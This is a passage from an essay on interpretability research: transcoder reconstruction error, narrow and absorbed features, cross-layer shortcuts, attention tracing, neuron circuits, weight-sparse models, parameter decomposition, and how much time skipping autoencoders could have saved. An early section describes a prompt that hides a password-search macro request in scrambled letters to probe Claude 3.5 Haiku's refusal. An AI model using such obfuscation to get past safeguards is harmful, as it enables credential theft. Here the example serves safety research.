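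Mazur and colleagues also measured how much those connections helped. FLUX.1 tends to give some objects their usual colour even when the prompt asks for another, such as white for a stop sign. Over eight such prompts with 30 images each, it produced the requested colour 36% of the time. Suppressing its feature for red raised this to 56%, and also suppressing three features chosen from an attribution graph raised it to 82%. Replacing those three with the features that most often fired together with the red one gave 77%, which was not significantly different from 82%. This method needs no graph and would work with an autoencoder. The graph's clearer benefit was that its choices ruined the object less often, in 14% of images instead of 22%.

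### Reconstruction error

Transcoders still missed some information. The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model had a normalised error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7%, even though the transcoder had three times as many features and 235 of them were active at once.

The method also fails completely on some prompts, which averages don't show. In one example, the prompt asks Haiku to write an office macro, then gives the rest of the request in scrambled letters that spell out a search for passwords. Haiku refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so a researcher can see that refusal features are active but can't trace what activated them. Ameisen and colleagues think this is unsurprising, because the prompt is very different from typical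 text. But people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts, so the method may be weakest on the prompts that safety researchers most need to study.

Replications found errors of similar size. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released *CLT-Forge*, a library for training cross-layer transcoders, and tested it on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Their transcoders explained about 70% to 80% of the variance in MLP outputs, with replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. In the FLUX.1 graphs, errors, including those from leaving parts of the graph unexplored, carried 30% of the influence on features in the image stream. Lindsey and colleagues also reported that error nodes often prevented them from tracing important circuits.

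Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, measured how errors accumulate when a model runs on transcoders alone. They used a 12-layer image classifier that divides each picture into patches and collects the result in a summary token. Their cross-layer transcoder explained about 91% of the variance, averaged over layers. They then replaced different sets of MLP layers and measured accuracy on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images:

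| MLP layers replaced | Tokens affected | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 61.65% | 61.65% |
| All 12 | Summary token only | 61.40% | 61.74% |
| Last 5 | All | 61.10% | 62.08% |
| Last 9 | All | 56.16% | 54.84% |
| All 12 | All | 53.89% | 51.12% |

Most of the damage came from the early layers, where small errors in the patches affect every later layer. When every layer was replaced on every token, the cross-layer transcoder did slightly worse than the per-layer ones on all three datasets that Chatzoudis and colleagues tested. Ameisen and colleagues had found the reverse in their language model, so the cross-layer design does not reliably prevent errors from building up.

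Predicting the layer's output doesn't reduce the error by itself either. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* compared plain transcoders with autoencoders at six layers of Pythia-160M. The transcoders explained slightly less variance at five layers and the same amount at the other. A "skip transcoder", which adds a linear path, explained more than the autoencoder at all six. But when Lindsey and colleagues tried skip transcoders on GPT-2, the lower error did not improve the replacement score. They suspect that the linear path also passes on errors from earlier layers.

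They also trained the transcoders for all layers together to make the replacement model's predictions match the original's. This reduced the difference between the two sets of predictions, measured as KL divergence, from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. Draye and colleagues tried training for the replacement score directly and got unstable results. Nobody had found a simple way to get both small errors and complete graphs.

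### Features that are too narrow

Transcoder features are often easier to describe than autoencoder features. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, written explanations of transcoder features also stayed accurate for weaker activations, where explanations of autoencoder features tended to fail. But an easily described feature can still be narrower than the concept a researcher wants.

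Ameisen and colleagues used twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" to test whether the transcoder had a general feature for saying that word. No feature was active on all twelve. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew, as they had in autoencoders. A smaller transcoder would have more general features but capture less of the computation. Grouping narrow features into supernodes by hand works around the problem for one prompt, but another prompt may activate a different set for the same concept.

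Other groups found similar cases. Researchers at the company Goodfire used a cross-layer transcoder to re-examine GPT-2's "greater-than" circuit on a prompt with the year 1711, and found a feature that was active only when the starting year ended in a number close to 11. Models seemed to find a rhyme for "bent" by combining features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with a dedicated rhyme feature. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model combines these rough rules or the transcoder had split a single rule.

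Arithmetic shows why this is hard to decide. Before its threshold, a feature that reads two numbers directly adds a contribution from each. If $p(x,y)$ is the total for the sum $x+y$, then

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4)$$

A feature for "the answer is 5" should fire on both cases on the left, but then it must also fire on at least one case on the right, where the answers are 4 and 6. So no feature can recognise a sum in one step. Ameisen and colleagues found that the transcoder instead has intermediate features for particular combinations, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. The model's own neurons have the same limit, so some narrow features may reflect a step that the model needs.

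Narrow features can still hide a simpler pattern. Research by Kantamneni and Tegmark suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs instead show addition as a table of separate combinations. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as "shattering" the geometry. They say it happens because the training objective rewards transcoders for preserving information but not the relationships between numbers.

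### Absorption and dead features

Absorption clearly returned. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* measured it with a standard test based on the first letters of words. These are the scores on Pythia-160M, where a higher score means more absorption:

| Layer | Autoencoder | Plain transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.5 | 54.1 | 60.3 |
| 2 | 14.5 | 47.4 | 33.5 |
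| 4 | 19.3 | 62.2 | 40.5 |
| 6 | 8.2 | 15.6 | 31.3 |
| 8 | 18.1 | 82.9 | 45.1 |
| 10 | 36.4 | 30.5 | 33.9 |

Both kinds of transcoder scored worse than the autoencoder at four of the six layers, though the scores are noisy, with margins of 6 to 30 points. In larger models, skip transcoders did better than autoencoders at three of four layers in Gemma 2 2B but at only two of eight in Llama 3.2 1B. The data don't show that transcoders are worse overall, but they give no sign that transcoders fix this failure.

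Absorption was unlikely to decrease, because these dictionaries used TopK, which encourages absorption as a sparsity penalty does. TopK limits how many features can be active at once, so a feature for "short" that also represents the initial S frees a place for another feature. The paper says that changing the target can't remove such inefficiencies, and suggests borrowing a newer autoencoder design, the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of different sizes.

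Dead features also returned in transcoders. In tests by Lindsey and colleagues, JumpReLU and ReLU transcoders had many of them when settings were poorly chosen, and TopK transcoders had the same problem. Anthropic's January 2025 remedy, which pushes up the response of any feature below its threshold, helped, but it sometimes kept features active without making them useful. A low count of dead features was therefore no longer good evidence that training had gone well.

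Dead units seem to be a general problem of wide, sparse layers, since they also appeared in Korznikov and colleagues' sparse language model, whose neurons are part of the model itself and aren't trained to copy anything. The researchers had to reset inactive neurons every 1,000 steps, a technique they took from autoencoder work, and 3.5% were still dead at the end. In a version with twice as many neurons per layer, 22.9% were dead. A group that had started with transcoders would almost certainly have had to solve the same problem.

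### Cross-layer transcoders can skip steps

The cross-layer design also introduced a fault that ordinary autoencoders cannot have. A feature that writes to many layers can represent one property that lasts through all of them, but it can also replace a multi-step computation.

The long chain of Copenhagen features that Ameisen and colleagues found with per-layer transcoders may be an example. Those features also activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder moves the whole chain into layer 1, so this interaction disappears. If the interaction also occurs in the original model, the simpler graph gives the wrong mechanism.

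A network small enough to check by hand shows that this can happen. Researchers chose the weights of a two-layer network so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR means that the two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \qquad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$

$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \qquad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The other pair does the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer combines the results:

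$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

This is 1 only if both pairs differ. The computation therefore takes two steps, and the second step depends on the first.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder and per-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs, and both kinds reproduced the network's outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoder for the second layer read the intermediate values, as the real neuron does. But with a strong enough sparsity penalty, the cross-layer transcoder used no second-layer features at all. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. Anyone reading its graph would conclude that the answer comes straight from the inputs.

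A single first-layer unit can recognise one of the four correct combinations, for example with

$$\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$$

which is 1 when $a=c=1$ and $b=d=-1$, and 0 on the other 15 inputs. Four such units give the right answer on every input in the training data. They stop matching the network outside it. With $a=2$, $b=-1$ and $c=d=1$, the original network gives $e=2$ and $i=1$, but all four units give 0. A shortcut can therefore reproduce all the training data and still predict the wrong behaviour on new inputs.

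The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because it favors features that write to many layers, so extending an active first-layer feature adds less to the penalty than activating another feature in the second layer. Penalizing each layer's decoder separately would remove this advantage, but in an informal trial on Qwen 3 it made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers.

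Real language models show signs of the same bias, though nobody knows their true circuits. When the researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2, the cross-layer one often had over three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer ones were about equally active throughout. The two kinds also gave different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B continues the MIT software licence with "sell". The cross-layer graph suggested pure memorisation. The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing these changed the answer to "selling". These features had the same kind of effect on an invented licence, which is good evidence that the model uses them. But the per-layer graph could still be wrong about how much they contribute to the memorised text.

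### Explaining attention

Attribution graphs also left attention unexplained because they held it fixed. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this in July 2025. Before the softmax, a head's attention score depends on the residual stream at two positions: the query, where the head writes, and the key, which it may read from. If $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the vectors there, the score is

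$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix for each head. Writing each vector as a sum of features, a bias and an error turns this into a sum over pairs. The contribution of feature $i$ at the query and feature $j$ at the key is

$$f_i(x_q)\, f_j(x_k)\; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j$$

where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the features' directions. A researcher can list the largest terms to see which pairs made the head attend there. This explains the score at one position, but the softmax makes positions compete, so a researcher may also need to look at why the head did not attend elsewhere.

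The method filled in the missing step in the "Aunt Sally" example. Some heads first copy the information that the previous word was "Aunt" onto the word "Sally". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" because they match names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle features from these heads' input at "Sally", the model predicted common names for aunts instead.

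It also corrected one of their guesses. When Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads responded if the colour and the fruit matched, and another responded if they clashed. Haiku did not seem to recall the right colour and then compare it with the one in the question. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

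To connect these explanations to a graph, the researchers also needed to know which heads carried each edge. This is difficult with transcoders because an edge can skip many layers and pass through several heads. If a path crosses ten layers with 16 heads each, and at each layer it can go through one head or bypass them all, there are $17^{10}$ possible routes, or about two trillion. The researchers needed features at every layer so that each edge would pass through only one layer of attention.

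The researchers tried sparse replacements for the attention layers, and also tried autoencoders on the attention outputs alongside transcoders. With both methods, errors accumulated until error nodes dominated the graphs. They went back to autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, which reduced the errors but brought back the original difficulty that connections through MLP layers were not linear. The researchers had to estimate these connections from gradients that might apply only to one prompt. They accepted this limitation in order to explain attention. In 2026, both *CLT-Forge* and *DifFRACT* kept transcoders and left attention fixed.

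## Whether the autoencoder stage could have been skipped

In 2025 and 2026, researchers found three ways to study circuits in language models without sparse autoencoders or transcoders. One group traced circuits through the model's own neurons, another trained models with very few connections, and a third split up the model's weights. If these methods work, circuit research doesn't strictly need learned dictionaries of features. The methods are weaker evidence about what people could have done in 2022, because all three groups knew the autoencoder literature well and borrowed from it.

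### Circuits made of neurons

Ameisen and colleagues had said that their graph method would also work on raw neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tried a closely related method on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. They used the same subject–verb agreement tests as Marks and colleagues, with 300 pairs of sentences for finding each circuit and 40 for testing it. Their measure $m$ is the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong forms of the verb. To test a circuit $C$, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and calculated

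$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit set to its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit does the job alone. Completeness uses the same formula but sets the circuit's own units to their averages, so the ideal score is 0.

Neurons did well in this test after two changes. The first was to measure neurons by the activations inside the MLP layer, before the second matrix mixes them. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Each coordinate is a sum over all the neurons, so a single active neuron changes nearly all of them. Switching to the inner activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, so part of the apparent advantage of autoencoder features had come from a weak baseline.

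The second change was in how Arora and colleagues estimated each neuron's importance. They replaced an average of gradients at ten points with RelP, which needs only one backward pass through a linear version of the model. RelP freezes attention and normalisation, as transcoder graphs do, and also part of each neuron's activation function. Llama's MLP layers multiply some quantities together, so multiplying each input by its gradient counts the output twice. If the output is $ab$, then $a$ and $b$ each get $ab$ of credit. RelP halves the gradient at these multiplications so that the credit adds up to $ab$.

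With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Circuits of autoencoder features needed about as many units.

Arora and colleagues also traced how a version of the model trained for conversation finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. From the 257 neurons their method selected, they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. These matched the groups that Anthropic had found with a cross-layer transcoder in a different model. Strengthening or suppressing five of the six groups changed the model's answer in the expected way. Across 50 similar questions, adjusting one particular neuron usually made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

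The agreement tests show that a small number of neurons can control a behaviour, but not that people can understand those neurons. The researchers chose fewer than one in ten of the neurons in the Dallas circuit, picking those whose descriptions made sense. They concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

They took their benchmark and much of their code from autoencoder work by Marks and colleagues, and autoencoders were the standard to beat. They preferred neurons partly because of autoencoders' reconstruction error and the splitting and absorption of learned features. But little of this is essential to the method. A test of verb agreement doesn't depend on autoencoders, and other researchers had published similar linear rules for transformers in 2022. The neuron descriptions came from an automated system designed for neurons.

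A group using the same method in 2022 might still have had worse results. Arora and colleagues suspect that newer MLP designs, like Llama's, make neurons sparser. They also point out that nobody had tested the tracing method of *Circuit Tracing* with neurons in place of the transcoder's features and nothing else changed. The neuron baseline in *Circuit Tracing* also removed all weak activations. It is therefore unknown how much dictionaries improve circuit tracing.

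### Models trained with few connections

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) returned to the older plan of making the model itself easier to read. Leo Gao had led OpenAI's 2024 work on very large autoencoders. The group trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept across many neurons.

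The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still do it with all other units fixed at their averages. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in an early layer fires on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The circuit therefore explains why the head attends where it does, which a standard attribution graph leaves out.

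In another task, the model has to close a nested list. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text and uses this average as the nesting depth. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list should dilute the average and cause a mistake. The model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a plausible description of a neuron, because the explanation predicted an error the researchers had not yet seen.

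The signal's strength encodes the depth of nesting, so a researcher can't interpret it just by checking whether it is on or off. One of the counterexamples that led Anthropic to give up on sparse training also stored information in the strength of a neuron's activity. Anthropic had penalised active neurons, whereas Gao and colleagues limited the number of weights. Gao and colleagues' models still had some units with several meanings, especially in the circuits for harder tasks. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained individually, which isn't true of ordinary models.

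This approach draws less on autoencoders than on the 2022 attempt to train readable neurons, and a group could have started on it then. The main obstacle is that the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers also couldn't get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

Gao and colleagues therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two together, along with small networks called bridges, which convert the ordinary model's activations at each layer into the sparse model's activations and back. They note that each bridge can be seen as a sparse autoencoder whose hidden units are the sparse model's own activations. So although they had avoided autoencoders, they ended up with something very similar when they had to explain an existing model. It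 also had many dead neurons. In August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues had asked whether sparse training could make transcoders unnecessary. It had not done so for large models that already exist.

### Splitting up the weights

Of the three, parameter decomposition was the most clearly motivated by the faults of autoencoders. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues objected that autoencoders have large reconstruction errors, find no unique set of features, and leave the geometry of those features unexplained. They also doubted that sparsity was a reliable sign of a good explanation. The group included Lee Sharkey, who had helped run the first autoencoder trial in 2022, and Lucius Bushnaq, who had been planning to train transcoders in April 2024.

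Their method writes all the weights of a network, $\theta$, as a sum of components:

$$\theta = \sum_c P_c$$

Braun and colleagues' method aims to split a network into simple components, only a few of which are needed on any one input. At each training step, it estimates how much each component matters to the output, runs the network with only the most important ones, and trains them to give the original answer. They say this resembles the training of TopK autoencoders. They also ran into dead components, so when they decomposed a toy network that used 50 neurons to compute 100 functions, they started with 130 components so that enough would survive. The method found a component for each function.

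In this first version, every component could be as large as the network itself, so it worked only on toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the cost by dividing each weight matrix into much smaller pieces, each the product of two vectors. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then applied an improved version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. A separate network gives each piece a score $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for how much the model needs it at each token. Training replaces every weight matrix with

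$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same. A piece with a score of 0 can be fully on, fully off or anywhere in between without making a difference. The researchers choose some of the values $m_c$ at random and others by searching for the combination that does the most damage.

This requirement is meant to prevent feature splitting. Suppose a layer multiplies one number by 1. A transcoder could use one feature to do this in physics texts and another in history texts, with only one active at a time. If these were pieces of the weights, they would add up to 2 instead of 1. Turning on the "unneeded" one would also double the output, so training strongly favors a single piece. When Bushnaq and colleagues raised the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number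 of live features in their transcoders grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

In their main decomposition, the model used an average of 205 pieces per token, out of about 10,000 live ones. With only the pieces that the scores marked as needed, the model predicted text as well as it had after 8% to 12% of its original training. This is a considerable loss, though the method replaced the attention layers as well as the MLP layers. With standard training objectives, the method predicted text better than transcoders at the same sparsity, but it had no clear lead when both had the same objective. The guarantee about unneeded pieces is also only approximate. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, and 25 after 160 steps.

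The method did make progress on attention. Two of its pieces, spread over several heads, make those heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the interaction between the two pieces eliminated this behaviour in every head that had shown it moderately or strongly.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) also mentions splitting as a reason to look beyond activations. So the faults of autoencoders did push researchers towards a new method, and they explained this at length in their papers on it. The first transcoder proposals contain no comparable discussion. If disappointment with autoencoders had been the main reason for transcoders, their inventors would probably have said so too.

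### How many months were at stake

The ingredients for a transcoder existed by September 2022, when *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared. Anthropic's first convincing language-model dictionary came in October 2023. The MLP stretchers followed in December 2023, and the first careful study of transcoders came in April 2024, 19 months after *Toy Models*. *Circuit Tracing* came out in March 2025.

These dates allow rough estimates of how long other routes might have taken. A group might have tried transcoders first, starting in December 2022, when Conjecture published its inconclusive autoencoder trial. Autoencoder researchers needed about ten months from then to produce convincing results. A transcoder group might have needed only seven months if it had tested circuits from the beginning, or 16 if its early failures had been hard to diagnose. That would put a convincing small study between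 July 2023 and April 2024, though the later date is no improvement on what happened.

That group would still have had to train large transcoders and build readable graphs. This actually took 11 months, with help from the many people who were improving autoencoders. Without that help, it could have taken 17 months. The group would have produced a counterpart to *Circuit Tracing* between June 2024 and September 2025.

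In a less drastic counterfactual, autoencoders succeed on schedule, but somebody pursues transcoders as soon as they are first proposed. If the MLP-stretcher researchers had spent two or three months testing their dictionaries on circuits, they would have finished in February or March 2024. A large laboratory might then have needed seven to eleven months to reach attribution graphs. The shorter figure allows two months to notice that features repeat across layers, plus the five months that actually passed between Anthropic's crosscoder note and *Circuit Tracing*.

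| Route | First circuits with transcoders | Graphs of a commercial model | Difference from what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoders tried first, from December 2022 | July 2023 to April 2024 | June 2024 to September 2025 | 9 months earlier to 6 months later |
| Transcoders pursued once proposed, from December 2023 | February to March 2024 | September 2024 to February 2025 | 1 to 6 months earlier |
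| Actual route | April 2024 | March 2025 | None |

The ranges depend on guesses about how fast people would have worked, so their relative sizes are more useful than the exact figures. At best, skipping autoencoders would have saved three months more than following up the first proposal. It could also have lost time, because the group would have had to find out by itself whether large dictionaries were readable and how to train them.

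The answer also depends on which graphs count as the main achievement. Two groups had already drawn transcoder graphs for GPT-2 small by May 2024. Lindsey and colleagues found that ordinary per-layer transcoders produced worse graphs than cross-layer ones, but not dramatically worse. If the GPT-2 graphs count as the main achievement, skipping the autoencoder stage could have saved nine months at most.

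None of these estimates includes graphs of neurons, which need no dictionary. If the neurons of older models had been good enough for this purpose, the first useful graphs might have come in 2023. Running the method of Arora and colleagues on models from 2022 would be a fairly easy way to test this.

### The argument for each side

The argument that researchers could have skipped autoencoders is that transcoders required little beyond the ideas about superposition published in September 2022. Several people arrived at transcoders within months of one another, so the idea probably wasn't very hard to have.

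But nearly all of the people who proposed transcoders came from autoencoder work, and they had the idea only after a year in which apparently nobody proposed one. On this view, the proposals came close together because they had a common cause in October 2023, so their timing is evidence of dependence.

The lack of proposals before October 2023 is weaker evidence than it looks, because few people were working on dictionaries then. Suppose, for illustration, that there were ten in the year before October 2023 and 100 in the three months after. That makes 120 person-months with no proposals, followed by 300 with two. At the later rate, the earlier year would have produced 0.8 proposals on average, and the chance of getting none is $e^{-0.8}$, or about 45%. So a year without proposals could easily have happened even if autoencoders had done nothing to suggest the idea. In that case, autoencoders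 would still have mattered because they attracted the other 90 people.

The history of the MLP stretchers is harder to reconcile with the direct route, because those researchers had a working transcoder and dropped it. Evidently the idea was not enough, and someone also had to care about following a computation through an MLP layer, as Dunefsky and colleagues did after their sprint with autoencoders.

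A supporter of the direct route can reply that the stretcher researchers might have continued if they hadn't already had autoencoders that looked about as good. This plausibly explains why they stopped, but it is less convincing about the evidence, because in December 2023 they could judge their features against an autoencoder's, while a year earlier there was nothing to compare them with.

The strongest argument for dependence is the amount of compute that large transcoders need. Ameisen and colleagues estimated 210 GPU hours for Gemma 2 2B, assuming a billion tokens of training data. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 15 times as many features and was trained on 16 times as many tokens. If compute grows in proportion to both, that run would take about 50,000 GPU hours, even for a model no wider or deeper than Gemma. Few managers would approve that much compute for a method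 that had never produced a readable feature.

Training large transcoders required earlier evidence that sparse dictionaries were worth the money. Autoencoders provided that evidence, but small transcoders could have provided it instead. Dunefsky and colleagues trained small transcoders in a few hours or less, and a small group could have trained even the Gemma transcoder, which took 210 hours. A laboratory could then have moved to large transcoders in stages, as it did with autoencoders.

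The direct route to transcoders looks easier in hindsight than it was, because we now know which ideas from 2022 to combine. A researcher at the time could also have tried to train more readable neurons, used sparse coding on activations, developed the theory based on polytopes, or looked for features by decomposing weight matrices. A group choosing at random between transcoders and these four alternatives would have had a one in five chance of picking transcoders. Even with the most optimistic saving of nine months, the average gain would have been less than two months.

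There is also only one history to examine, and it involved few people. Sharkey worked on the first autoencoder trial, a transcoder for attention layers, and parameter decomposition. Olah helped write the 2021 framework, the first large dictionary study, an early transcoder proposal, and *Circuit Tracing*. If one or two people had taken other jobs, the order might have been different. The later alternatives don't make up for this, because they all came after autoencoders and because failed attempts at something different are less likely to end in a paper.

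### Fewer steps or faster steps

The value of skipping a stage depends on how much of the work has to happen in sequence. In *a note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares imagines that making advanced AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel five-year chunks, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years of sequential work. Four more researchers could work on those pieces at the same time, but the project would take 25 years even with another thousand researchers.

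The figures are invented for illustration, and the move to attribution graphs was much shorter, with roughly three steps. Researchers first had to learn that a sparse dictionary could be readable, which took 13 months from September 2022. Showing that transcoders could trace a circuit took another six months, and making the graphs work on a commercial model took 11 more. The direct route would have combined the first two steps by using transcoders to test readability and circuits together, but it would still have needed the third. The total wait of two and a half years is close to the couple of years that Ord found in business examples, though a single method within one field is weak evidence of how long a whole research programme would take.

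Shortening each step would also save time, though training runs account for little of the 30 months. The 210 GPU-hours for Gemma 2 2B would take about 26 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, if the work divided perfectly among them. The transcoder for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 20 days on the same machine, or a few days on several.

More of the time goes into preparation, repeated attempts and reading the results. Lindsey and colleagues report that saving the activations of every layer of a 1-billion-parameter model, for a billion tokens, takes more than 130 terabytes. Researchers must then find good settings, and published advice sometimes conflicts. Ameisen and colleagues found that training was significantly worse without shuffling the tokens, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found that shuffling made little difference to the final result. Interpreting the results is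 also slow. Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of the three circuits they studied closely, even though those came from models designed to be readable.

AI can do some of this work. In August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues were still asking whether AI agents could propose and test explanations of a model's behaviour without help. By 2026, Arora and colleagues had built a system that traces neuron circuits and describes them automatically. Bushnaq and colleagues used automatic labels for their pieces of the weights, but the labels did not show that some pieces respond mainly to a token's position in the text.

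If AI made every step ten times faster, the largest estimated saving from skipping autoencoders would fall from nine months to less than one. But AI may not speed up everything equally. Suppose that a third of the 30 months went into deciding what to try and persuading others that it was worthwhile. If AI made only the rest ten times faster, the whole process would still take 12 months, ten of them spent on that third. Trammell makes the same kind of argument about automated research, where the part that isn't sped up is experiments that must wait for one another.

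The four months after the MLP stretchers appeared are a small example of such a delay. Faster GPUs would not have helped, because the code already worked. The researchers had no particular reason to test it on circuits. A team with cheap AI labour could have routinely run that test on every variant of its dictionaries, and might have found the advantage of transcoders without guessing where to look.
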